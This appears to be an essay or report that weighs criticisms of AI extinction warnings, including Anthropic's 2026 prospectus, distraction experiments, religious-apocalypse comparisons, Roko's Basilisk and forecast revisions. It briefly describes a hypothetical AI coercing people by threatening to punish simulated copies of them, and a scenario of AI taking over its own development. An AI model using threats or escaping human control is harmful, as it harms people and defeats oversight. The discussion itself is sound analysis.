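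Sincere executives who also profit would probably accept some real losses but prefer losses that their competitors share. Anthropic's conduct fits this fairly well. In February 2026, the company dropped its promise to stop development unilaterally if its safety measures were inadequate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Of these, Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match that. Such an essay might come from someone who honestly believed that a less careful rival would overtake him, or from someone who wanted his rivals to slow down while he was ahead. Anthropic's response when an evaluator wants to publish something embarrassing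 would be more revealing.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was more expensive. The company refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War also designated it a national security risk. Anthropic won most of its case in a district court in August, but an appeal panel upheld the designation in September. Nolan reports that the company warned in the prospectus that the dispute could drive customers away whatever the courts decide. This is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes lose business over a principle, but a company could hold this principle about surveillance and weapons without thinking that AI might kill everyone.

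Who leaves an AI company affects who is left to speak for it. Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety and resigned in September, before his shares had vested. He said that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", according to Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Critics Warn of Potential Threat*. If researchers who want to stop keep leaving, and those who are frightened but willing to continue stay, the remaining staff will come to share their leaders' mixture of alarm and ambition without anybody planning it. One resignation can illustrate this process but not establish it. The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" also complicates the explanation, because it suggests that people can press for restraint without resigning. To test the explanation, an outsider would need to compare the views of employees who left with those of employees who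 stayed.

The White House accord of 29 September is much weaker evidence than the pauses. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, according to *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, September 2026). A company would sign it whether it feared a catastrophe or wanted to avoid a stricter law.

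### A prospectus that mentions extinction

Anthropic wrote in its prospectus, published on 26 October, that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged that people inside the company shared this concern. The section on risks takes up 93 of the document's 335 pages. The State of AI argues that this changed the nature of the warnings, because a company is legally liable for what it tells investors but not for warning the public on a podcast.

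But the law mostly punishes companies for leaving risks out. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, so a prospectus that didn't mention it would have helped any shareholder who later wanted to sue. A Semafor columnist was already wondering in September how the lawyers would word it (*How do you price the end of the world?*, 2026). Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly list a wide range of risks. The length of the risk section is therefore not very informative. Anthropic's has 69,800 words and Meta's has 15,600, but another company in the same comparison used 50,400 (Mills, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, 2026).

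The founders' letter to investors is more useful to critics, because nobody obliged the founders to discuss AI's dangers in it. They wrote that they had started Anthropic largely to help the world get AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* observes that the company presented the share sale itself as a step towards reducing the risks. The danger is plainly part of the pitch. The founders may still believe every word, though, since any organisation raising money to reduce a danger would mention that danger.

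Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion by selling shares at $83 each. The shares closed 17% higher on the first day, at $97.17, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). The prospectus's warnings did not scare investors off, but this doesn't show that they attracted any, since nobody can know what the shares would have sold for without them. Investors also had good commercial reasons to buy. Mint's *Anthropic warns of ‘catastrophic threat to humanity’* reports that the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 14 times that of a year earlier. The share price suggests that investors doubted Anthropic would slow down much, because a valuation of $1.5 trillion makes sense only if the company keeps growing fast.

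The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, accuses Anthropic of saying one thing in public and another in private. He told reporters that its leaders warn of uncontrollable self-improving AI while boasting to prospective investors that it is their "competitive advantage", according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). By then, however, the boast and the warnings were a few pages apart in the same public filing. Such openness is inconsistent with secret cynicism, though the company may still want two incompatible things.

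The Center for AI Safety alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight. The allegation is unproved, but lobbying is a good place to look for insincerity because companies do much of it out of sight. To judge the claim fairly, we would need to know which clauses Anthropic opposed and why, since a company might object to a bill because it was badly drafted or because it would have regulated the company effectively.

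Warnings can also attract the scrutiny that companies hire lobbyists to prevent. The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, Senator Elizabeth Warren quoted the company's phrase about existential risks in a statement asking the financial regulator to protect investors and Congress to restrain advanced AI. And if a model causes harm, the victims' lawyers can use the company's own warnings to argue that it knew of the danger. It would therefore be strange for a company to use such warnings as advertising, unless it expected the resulting rules to hurt its rivals more.

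The events of 2026 are hardest to reconcile with deliberate marketing. They are easier to explain if the warnings are sincere and also profitable. They provide little evidence about selection, because they show what a few companies did, not whom those companies and the newspapers put forward.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many of the same critics also argue that warnings of extinction distract from present harms. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in the reply *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". This charge doesn't depend on anyone's motives, since even an honest warning could crowd out other subjects. In a 2024 essay summarised in NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel makes the related complaint that researchers who deplore the harms of technology often study hyped inventions that few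 people use yet, instead of whatever is hurting people now.

Swoboda and colleagues break the distraction argument into four supposed effects: more hype and investment, executives who dominate policy debates, companies that steer discussion towards the future, and politicians who legislate for it. They find little support for any of them. California's governor, for example, signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risk. Interest in AI ethics, measured by web searches, held steady or grew as talk of extinction spread. But the search data cannot rule out that attention to present harms would have grown faster without that talk.

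An experiment can measure the effect of reading about extinction by comparing people who have read about it with similar people who haven't. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They registered their hypotheses in advance and assigned participants to read five news headlines, with short introductions, about existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read none. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of *The New York Times*.

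Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was, and how much it would matter. Reading about existential risks raised their ratings of AI's capability to cause them by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not reliably lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment it raised ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms by 0.18 points. In every group of the third experiment, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

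One result did suggest a distraction effect. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested, this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051, against 0.05). In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and could easily have been chance. Together, the experiments are good evidence against a large distraction effect, but they can't exclude a small one.

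They also asked participants to score risks, not choose between them. A participant can give extinction a higher score without taking points from biased hiring software, whereas an editor with one front page has to drop one story to make room for another. Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with years of news. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes words the conclusion carefully, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

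The two subjects may not be competing for public attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long, and that people worry more when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, warnings of extinction are a poor way to distract the public or to advertise AI to it. But a company doesn't need to persuade the public if it can persuade a small number of investors and government ministers.

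A parliamentary committee that plans ten hearings on AI and gives four of them to extinction may have only six left for everything else, even if its members care about welfare claimants as much as before. A foundation with a fixed budget faces the same choice with its grants. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people treat chatbots as human, counts Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulation. To find out whether institutions are distracted, researchers would have to follow the hearings, the lobbyists' meetings and the grants, and ask what each would have been about if nobody had mentioned extinction.

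## The comparison of AI forecasts with religious apocalypse

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that people would copy their minds into machines and live for ever. Commercial interest doesn't explain the prediction, since he worked at a university and had little to gain financially beyond sales of his book. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, saw a similarity to Jewish and Christian apocalypticism. Some Jews and Christians two thousand years ago expected the present world to end soon and a better one to replace it, where they would have bodies that could not die.

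### Geraci's three marks

Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, identified three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism. Believers feel alienated from the world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to live there in purified bodies. He took these features from ancient texts such as the Book of Revelation and looked for them in popular science books about robots and AI, especially those by Moravec and the American inventor Ray Kurzweil.

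Both authors' forecasts contain all three elements. They feel alienated from the body because it learns slowly, forgets quickly and takes its knowledge with it when it dies. The new world they predict is a universe that machines have turned into one enormous thinking computer. They expect people to enter it by "uploading", or copying the pattern of a brain into a machine, and they expect machines to resurrect the dead by simulating them. In their account, evolution rather than God makes this outcome certain. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) adds that the events follow a similar order. In Revelation, Jesus reigns on earth for a thousand years before God replaces the earth, and in the AI books technology creates a paradise on earth before machines replace biological life.

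Other authors fit the comparison less closely. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, places the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the computer scientist Hugo de Garis close to Moravec and Kurzweil. But Kevin Warwick, a British engineer, expects people to keep their bodies and add computers to their brains, and David Levy, who writes about robots, doesn't say precisely what will happen to humans. Warwick's case shows that the third mark needs a limit, because a cochlear implant also changes a body and nobody considers it apocalyptic.

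It is harder to say how many engineers believed any of this. For his 2010 book, also called *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and users of the virtual world Second Life. When he visited the robotics institute where Moravec had worked, many people there told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims before. In his online survey of robot enthusiasts, 30% had read at least one of the books, but they may not have agreed with what they read, and fans of the subject were probably more likely to respond. In 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* ran a special report on the singularity, the moment when machine intelligence is supposed to surpass ours. The report shows, as Geraci argues, that engineers took the idea seriously, but most of the contributors thought the singularity was centuries away or impossible. Geraci also acknowledges that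 Western robotics research mostly doesn't depend on these promises.

### Extinction, nuclear war and the climate

Moravec and Kurzweil look forward to the end of the present world, but many of the people who now warn about AI dread it. Suppose a researcher predicts that an AI will kill everybody and that nothing good will follow. Her forecast has none of the three marks of religious apocalypse, because she wants to keep the world and so isn't alienated from it, and she expects neither a better world nor a better body.

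Many worriers are more hopeful than that. They think a badly designed AI would kill us but a well-designed one might end disease and perhaps ageing, so the good half of their forecast has the second mark and sometimes the third. But in Revelation God has settled the outcome and people can only choose a side, whereas the worriers think that people will settle it themselves and that nobody will rescue them if they choose badly. Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas about extinction, draws a similar distinction in *X-Risk* (2020). The distinction matters in practice because someone who thinks God has fixed the date has no reason to lobby for a law on AI testing.

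Geraci and Robinson note that "apocalypse" now popularly means the end of the world from any cause, including nuclear war and ecological disaster, and they also apply the term to the fear of extinction by AI. Every warning of extinction is apocalyptic in this sense, whether or not it has anything to do with religion.

A physicist in the 1950s who calculated what hydrogen bombs would do to cities also showed none of Geraci's marks of apocalyptic thinking. Some American preachers of the time read atomic war into the Bible and welcomed it as a sign of Christ's return. Although these preachers were apocalyptic in the full sense, the bombs they preached about were real.

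The same goes for climate change. Some activists despise industrial society and hope for a harmonious life after it, so they have the first two marks, while a climatologist's temperature forecast has none. Researchers can test such forecasts without counting marks. In 2019, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 old projections, the earliest from 1970, with the temperatures that followed. All 17 had predicted warming, and ten matched the amount. AGI forecasters still lack such a record, and this weakness is equally serious whether or not their forecasts resemble religious prophecy.

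### Beth Singler at a conference and on LessWrong

The anthropologist Beth Singler studied both people who are hopeful about AI and people who are frightened of it. In March 2016 she attended a two-day conference of transhumanists, who hope that technology will free people from suffering, ageing and death. A philosophical society founded by undergraduates had hired a hall for it at an old British university. The society's Facebook group had 681 members, but only about 60 people came. Most were young white men studying philosophy or science, and men outnumbered women by about four to one.

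A speaker whom Singler calls E said there was a strong moral duty to end unpleasant experiences in every creature that can feel, and that technology could make people happier from birth. Audience members brought up *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that keeps its lower classes content with a drug. E replied that low moods go with defeat and submission, so happier citizens would be more active and upset the balance of power. The discussion moved on to descendants who might not be recognisably human and would leave the earth. E urged the young academics to do more than write journal articles.

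Singler thought this resembled an old religious story, with messy evolution replacing sin as the source of human greed and discontent, and technology replacing God as the force that would intervene in history. The society also wanted a single moral rule to guide all other ethical decisions. When Singler suggested in a discussion group for newcomers that this sounded rather like talk of God as the foundation of goodness, she met with a strong denial.

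The participants' denial doesn't refute her, because people can inherit a way of thinking without knowing where it came from. But it can't count as support for her either, because then the participants would have no way to disagree with her. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded utilitarianism, also wanted one rule for all of ethics, and he was critical of the church.

Singler also studied LessWrong, where she read the discussions without taking part. In the 2016 community survey she cites, the average respondent was 28 years old. Of those who answered the question on religion, 84.2% held no religious views, and 29.9% came from families with no religious affiliation or belief. The fears she found there came with long philosophical arguments, and one of these became notorious.

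### Roko's Basilisk

In 2010 a LessWrong member called Roko posted a thought experiment about a future AI that tries to do as much good as possible. The sooner people build this AI, the more suffering it can prevent, so it would want people in the past to have hurried. It can't change what they did, but if they can predict that it will punish anyone who knew about it and didn't help, the prediction may frighten them into helping. The AI would therefore have a reason to carry out the punishment, if necessary on simulated copies of people who had died. The threat can't influence someone who has never heard the argument, so punishing them would be pointless. Hearing the argument puts you in danger, which is why people named it after the basilisk, a mythical creature that turned anyone who saw it to stone.

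Roko's argument has an obvious flaw, because punishing people after the AI exists cannot make it arrive any sooner. To get around this, he relied on contested theories of decision-making in which an agent can benefit from being the kind that carries out its threats. He also had to assume that people should fear pain inflicted on copies of themselves.

Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, banned discussion of the Basilisk. He wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers, which would justify the ban even if the post's claims were false, as he hoped they were. The ban probably helped make the Basilisk famous. Critics suggested that the whole affair was a way to frighten people into donating to AI research. Some LessWrong members noticed the likeness to religion themselves. Some said they had heard the same story in Sunday school, and others compared it with Pascal's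 wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God because so much is at stake if he exists.

Singler sees the episode as an extreme case of what she calls "mind out of place". The anthropologist Mary Douglas explained dirt as "matter out of place", so soil that is fine in a garden is dirty on a dinner table. Singler suggests that AI makes people anxious when they perceive a mind where they don't expect one. The Basilisk is a mind that doesn't exist yet but still seems to make demands on living people.

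This explains some fears of AI better than others. It works well for a chatbot that declares its love to a journalist, or for the videos of leaping robots that made people on Twitter joke nervously about the *Terminator* films. It works much less well for Wiener's bottle factory, which ruins its owner without seeming to have a mind. Researchers could test the idea by describing two equally dangerous systems to people, one that chats and one that doesn't. If Singler is right, the one that chats should frighten them more.

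Singler also argues that anxiety underlies the transhumanists' hope, since distress at the present world makes them long for a better one. That may be true, but it is equally true of people who raise money for cancer research. If hope and despair both count as signs of anxiety, only indifference could count as evidence against the theory.

It is also unclear how many people the Basilisk really frightened. Yudkowsky mentioned "some readers", and Singler quotes a Twitter user who said in 2018 that he would rather not have children than let an AI torment them. She could not ask him whether he meant it because she was observing online discussions without taking part. At the conference, however, she could put her idea to the participants and hear their objections.

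### Resemblance, descent and need

People who compare AI forecasts with religion may be claiming that the forecasts resemble religious ones, that they developed from religious ones, or that people believe them because of a need that religion used to satisfy. Each claim could be true without the other two, so each needs its own evidence.

To show that AI forecasts resemble religious apocalypse, a researcher should list the features of religious apocalypse in advance and look for them in ordinary forecasts as well as AI forecasts. Geraci makes a convincing case for Moravec and Kurzweil, but he chose them because they fit. A fairer test would give readers who don't know the study's purpose a few hundred predictions about AI, war, medicine and the climate, and ask them to look for each feature. Without that comparison, it is easy to find likenesses to religion anywhere, even among football fans,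 who gather weekly, sing together and hope for victory after years of losing.

If AI forecasts descend from religious apocalypse, there must be a route from the old belief to the new one. In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble traced a route to modern engineers from medieval monks who thought that useful crafts could help restore what Adam had lost. Such a route makes descent possible, but similar ideas can also arise separately, as eyes did in squid and in people. People who fear death and are familiar with computers might think of uploading on their own. Geraci concedes that nobody could have predicted uploading from a study of ancient Christianity, though he thinks its appeal clearly comes from the apocalyptic tradition. The LessWrong survey is compatible with descent, because about 70% of respondents apparently came from families with some religion, but so did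 most Americans of their age, including those who never thought about AI.

The sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge argued in the 1980s that people trade with one another for what they want, and that they invent gods to provide immortality because no human can. People who stop believing in gods will then look for immortality elsewhere. Geraci has suggested that science now fills this role, though he doubts anyone can prove that religion began this way. Bainbridge is an unusual source for this argument because he helped found a transhumanist group, the Order of Cosmic Engineers, and expected technology to replace religion's imaginary rewards with real ones.

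If a need for salvation caused AI forecasts, people who had lost a religion should expect AGI sooner than people who never had one, even when both have the same education and jobs. Forecasters should also tend to predict immortality just in time to benefit from it. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for this second pattern in 2012 in a collection of old AI predictions and did not find it. More than a third of the forecasters predicted AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after the time they were writing. This pattern is embarrassing for the forecasters, but it doesn't suggest fear of death, since an 80-year-old has little to gain from a machine that arrives when he is 100. A need for salvation is also a poor explanation for forecasts of extinction.

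Only the last of the three claims comes close to a debunking argument, because a need for immortality might make people expect uploading whether or not it was possible. An idea can descend from Christianity and still be correct, and a resemblance to religion doesn't show what caused a belief.

### Evidence from Japan and India

If these forecasts come from Christianity, they should be rarer where few people are Christian, and Japan seems to fit that prediction. Shinto priests performed rituals when factories introduced their first industrial robots, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. Geraci found that this more welcoming attitude toward robots came without the promise of escape from the body. But he later acknowledged that Japanese officials and companies have also spent decades encouraging people to welcome robots, so religion may explain only part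 of the attitude.

In 2010 Robert Geraci wrote that nobody knew how India's religions might affect robotics. In *Futures of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he compares India with the United States and reports that the apocalyptic view of AI has spread from America to other countries. If Indian engineers took the idea from American books, it has a traceable history and did not simply occur to everyone who saw a computer. It would also mean that a person doesn't need a Christian upbringing to find the idea persuasive. Many Hindus already believe that the self moves from one body to another, which might make mind uploading attractive for reasons unrelated to the Book of Revelation.

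The best evidence on whether AI forecasts descend from religious ideas of apocalypse would come from Indian engineers who had never read Kurzweil or seen an American film about robots, though such engineers must be hard to find by now. If they expected the same future, descent would look much less likely.

Syed Mustafa Ali, who took part in the same 2018 conference on AI and apocalypse as Geraci and Singler, objects that Geraci leaves out the history of race and colonialism. If he is right, a history that traces AI forecasts from ancient Judaea through Christian theology to California omits some of their origins.

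### The argument from failed prophets

Someone can use the likeness to religion without explaining where it came from. Briggs (2022), in *The AI messiah*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines a man who says that God is coming, perhaps in 200 years but perhaps in 20. If we prepare, we will have heaven on earth, and if we don't, we will all die or worse. Briggs claims that most arguments for spending heavily on AI safety have the same form. His argument can be set out like this:

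1. Many people have predicted that a godlike being will soon arrive, and that our preparations will decide between paradise and ruin.
2. So far, all of them have been wrong.
3. The warning about AI is a prediction of this kind.
4. So, unless we have strong separate evidence, we should give it almost no weight.

In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci raises a similar doubt about immortal robot bodies, asking why this apocalyptic vision should come true when no other has. He adds that Kurzweil and Moravec answer by pointing to machines that already exist.

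Several people who replied to Briggs attacked the third premise. One commenter imagined a physicist in 1942 warning of atomic weapons and an Aztec scout in 1519 reporting strangers in giant boats. The Aztecs' priests had a terrible record of prediction, but the Spaniards were real and soon destroyed the empire. If AI belongs with new weapons and invasions, the people warning about it belong to a group with a much better record. Briggs answered that he meant only predictions that promise paradise as well as ruin.

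The probability that a warning about AI is right depends heavily on which group of predictions you start from, and the record of past prophets doesn't show which group to choose. To use invented figures, if one prediction in 200 of Briggs's kind comes true, the starting odds are 1 to 199. If today's AI systems are 40 times as likely to exist if the warning is right as if it is wrong, the odds rise to 40 to 199, a probability of about 17%. If you start instead with warnings about new technology, and one in ten of those comes true, the same evidence raises the probability to about 82%.

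Other commenters thought the evidence for a belief mattered more than the group that held it. One asked what we should make of the man's story if prayers to the approaching god already worked, companies had made billions from industrial prayer, and the prayers grew more effective every year. Another compared the worriers to an incurable optimist who says the weather is lovely. The optimist's word means little, but you can check the weather yourself by going outside.

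A third commenter admitted that people are often right to ignore a clever argument for a strange conclusion, because they have heard many that were wrong. He trusted the argument about AI because he thought the AI safety community reasoned better than most groups that expect the end of the world. He may be right, but most of those groups presumably also believed they reasoned better than the others.

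The second premise also has weaknesses. If anyone had correctly predicted human extinction, nobody would be left to record it, so survivors will always find that every such prediction failed. This objection does not cover predicted events that would have left witnesses, such as the arrival of paradise or a flood that drowned half of North America. Many failed prophets also drew on the same few Christian texts, so their failures are closer to one repeated mistake than to many independent ones.

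AI's own failed forecasts make a better comparison. The failed predictions of Good and the Fifth Generation project are a good reason to distrust confident early dates. But people have also expected advances to take longer than they did. On the weekend of Singler's conference, the program AlphaGo was beating Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, when many experts had thought such a win was still a decade away.

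Briggs later wrote that people raised among Christian ideas may use messianic language to express their hopes and fears about AI, and that doubting the language is no reason for complacency. This position is sensible, but it takes away most of the original argument's force, because a danger can be real even if some of the people predicting it are unreliable.

### What happened when the flood didn't come

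Critics who expect AGI forecasts to fail sometimes add that failure will make the believers more fervent. The idea comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), in which the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago. Martin said beings from space had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. The psychologists and their paid observers joined the group by pretending to believe.

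No saucers came, and according to the book, Martin announced early in the morning that God had called off the flood because her group had spread so much light. Her followers had avoided publicity until then, but now they began talking to newspapers and looking for converts. The psychologists thought that people who have given up a lot for a belief, and have friends who share it, find it too painful to admit they were wrong, so they reassure themselves by persuading others. Festinger developed this into his theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs.

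Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, went through Festinger's papers, including a newly unsealed box of research notes, and concluded that the central story was false. Martin's followers had looked for converts for months before the flood was due. Charles Laughead, a doctor in the group, had announced a book of her teachings and written to editors, and a magazine had printed his letters. Martin claimed that the space beings had ordered her to spread the news. After the prophecy failed, she recanted and the group broke up.

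The psychologists also helped cause what they reported. Riecken, whom Martin called Brother Henry, had let the group treat him as a spiritual authority. When the saucers failed to appear, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him and made a speech about holding on to faith, which Riecken took as confirmation of the theory. Riecken then came back and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin wrote the message about God's mercy only after that.

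Some of Kelly's evidence is open to challenge. Several of the recruiting sessions he describes took place on 18 and 19 December, after the saucers had failed to arrive once, so Festinger could have called them a response to disappointment. That explanation fits the letters and messages from the spring and autumn less well. Kelly also cites studies of other groups, including Pentecostals, a Baha'i sect and Jehovah's Witnesses, in which failed predictions did not bring the expected increase in recruiting and often led to less of it. He argues that scholars overestimate how often groups survive a failed prophecy because the survivors are easier to find.

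The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* reported Kelly's criticisms, but not everyone thinks they overturn the wider research, according to a passage from the report quoted in the blog post *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?* (2025). That view seems fair, since many later studies of dissonance did not involve flying saucers. People do sometimes defend a mistake more loudly after others point it out. But critics of AI forecasters can no longer cite Martin's followers as proof that a failed prediction will make a group grow.

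Rationalists had also relied on the story. The LessWrong post *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* notes that Yudkowsky used the book as a source for an essay on how group beliefs harden. He argued there that when a prediction fails, the doubters leave first, so those who remain are more extreme on average. This could happen even if nobody became more fervent, so the argument may hold without its best-known example.

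### Forecasters who change their dates

AI forecasters have also had disappointments. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. Kokotajlo already thought 2028 was a better guess. In November 2025, he wrote that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario and estimated "around 2030". In April 2026, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved their forecasts earlier. They estimated that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every four to four and a half months.

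A larger group's forecasts moved in the opposite direction over roughly the same period. In December 2024, the median estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was that the first general AI system would arrive in 2031. By July 2026, the median was October 2032, with about 1,900 people taking part.

A prophet who only wanted to keep a failed belief alive would probably postpone the date, not bring it forward. Kokotajlo also changed his mind before 2027 arrived and gave reasons that others could check. This is some evidence that his forecasts respond to what AI systems can do. It is not conclusive, because a forecaster who merely followed his friends' moods would also move his dates in both directions. To tell which explanation is right, someone would have to check whether his revisions came after new measurements or after other people's revisions.

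*AI 2027* is also harder to disprove than Martin's prophecy of a flood. If a forecaster gives an event only a 50% chance of happening by a certain date, one miss is very little evidence against him, so judging his accuracy takes many forecasts. A sceptic who says only that AGI is "decades away" is even harder to prove wrong.

A hard test would come if AI stopped improving for several years. According to Festinger's theory, the most committed forecasters would then try harder to win converts. If Kelly is right about Martin's followers, most of the forecasters would quietly turn to other things.

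## The claim that inherited ideologies drive the pursuit of AGI

Geraci looked for the origins of AI forecasts in texts two thousand years old. Other critics have looked to more recent sources, in 1960s California and the eugenics movement of the early twentieth century. They also want to explain why people are trying to build AGI at all, which is a slightly different question.

### Hippies and entrepreneurs

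In the mid-1990s many people expected the internet to remake society. Nicholas Negroponte of MIT thought it would flatten organisations and "help harmonize people", as Fred Turner recalls in *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006).

The London media theorists Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron offered an early explanation of the technology industry's optimism in *The Californian Ideology* (1995), an essay in the magazine *Mute*. They argued that the industry had combined the hippies' dislike of authority with the entrepreneurs' love of free markets. Both groups agreed that computers would liberate the individual, and neither saw much use for government. Barbrook and Cameron objected that public money had paid for much of early computing, including the internet, and that poor Californians were not being liberated.

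The Californian Ideology brought together hippies and entrepreneurs. According to *The Californian Ideology Revisited* (Uluorta and Quill, 2022), its contradictory elements were rooted in technological determinism, the belief that technology follows its own course and society has to adapt. This helps explain how people with opposed politics could share the same hopes. Some of the AI researchers Jasmine Sun interviewed reasoned similarly, saying that somebody would build AGI anyway. But the original essay on the ideology was a polemic, partly inspired by Marx and Engels, as Barbrook explains in *Polemic Becomes Canon* (Schneider, 2023), and it gives no figure for how many Californians held the ideology.

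Turner, a historian of media, traced the optimism through the career of Stewart Brand. Brand founded the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a guide to tools and books popular on communes, and later the WELL, an early online community. His address book included both the novelist Ken Kesey and the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, as McCarthy (2008) notes in a review of Turner's book. In 1995 Brand wrote an article for *Time* titled "We Owe It All to the Hippies". Turner thinks the counterculture and computing influenced each other. Many people on the communes had read Wiener and other cyberneticists, whose ideas grew out of military research, and had come to see society as a system of information that people could improve with better tools instead of elections. When the communes failed, Brand and his friends transferred this hope to computers.

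Turner traces particular people from one institution to the next, which is better evidence of inheritance than a similarity between two sets of ideas. But the hope about computers that these people passed on was a general one. I. J. Good had described the intelligence explosion in Britain before the hippie movement was widely known. A dislike of government also hardly fits people who worry about AI and want governments to stop it.

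### Seven movements and one acronym

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres proposed a different ancestry in a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*. They grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL:

- Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to improve their bodies and minds, for instance by living much longer or gaining new senses.
- Extropianism was a movement of the 1990s whose members discussed AI, mind uploading and life on other planets.
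- Singularitarianism is the view that machines will surpass human intelligence and that people should help to bring this about.
- Cosmism, in its modern form, is the hope that people will merge with technology and spread through the universe.
- Rationalism here means the movement around LessWrong.
- Effective altruism is the movement for doing the most good.
- Longtermism, which grew out of effective altruism, is the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority.

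Gebru and Torres claim that these movements descend from eugenics, share members and funders, and retain the eugenicists' prejudices, and that the movements' values explain why companies pursue AGI. According to Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the paper, also called *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they relied on the writings of leading figures, journalists' investigations of projects and funding, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. These sources can show what the leaders wrote and who paid them. They tell us much less about the thousands of engineers who do the work, because Gebru and Torres did no fieldwork among them.

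### Julian Huxley's other projects

Eugenicists sought to improve the human stock by encouraging people with traits they admired to have more children and trying to prevent people they considered unfit from having any. Gebru and Torres call this the first wave of eugenics. They date a second wave to the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to improve people within a single generation, and they regard the TESCREAL movements as examples of it.

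The biologist Julian Huxley connects the two waves. He popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, according to the University of Fribourg. The link between eugenics and transhumanism is therefore real, but Huxley was also the first head of UNESCO and a founding member of the World Wildlife Fund, and people don't generally reject wildlife conservation because of his eugenics.

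A defender of the thesis can answer that the wildlife fund doesn't try to improve human beings, whereas transhumanists do. This argument is better than the one from ancestry because it concerns what transhumanists want now. Transhumanists usually reply that they want people to choose their own improvements, while eugenicists had people sterilised by force. Gebru and Torres doubt that the difference is as large as transhumanists claim. One could debate this without mentioning Huxley, perhaps by asking how free parents would be to refuse an enhancement that every other child in the class had.

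The link to earlier ideologies is weaker for effective altruism. The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* objects that the movement began with the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, not with eugenicists, and that its early members mostly tried to get money to the world's poor. Ord and the transhumanist philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote a paper defending cognitive enhancement in 2006, so effective altruism and transhumanism were in contact early, but people can give a tenth of their salary to buy malaria nets without having any opinion about enhancement.

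### Friends, funders and an old email

The evidence for shared membership is much stronger. Almost every label in the acronym fits Bostrom or Yudkowsky, and both took part in the extropians' mailing list. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, a modern cosmist, popularised the term "artificial general intelligence" at the suggestion of Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, according to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* Many of Anthropic's founders and some of its early backers had ties to effective altruism. Critics have called the thesis a conspiracy theory, but people can join several overlapping movements without conspiring.

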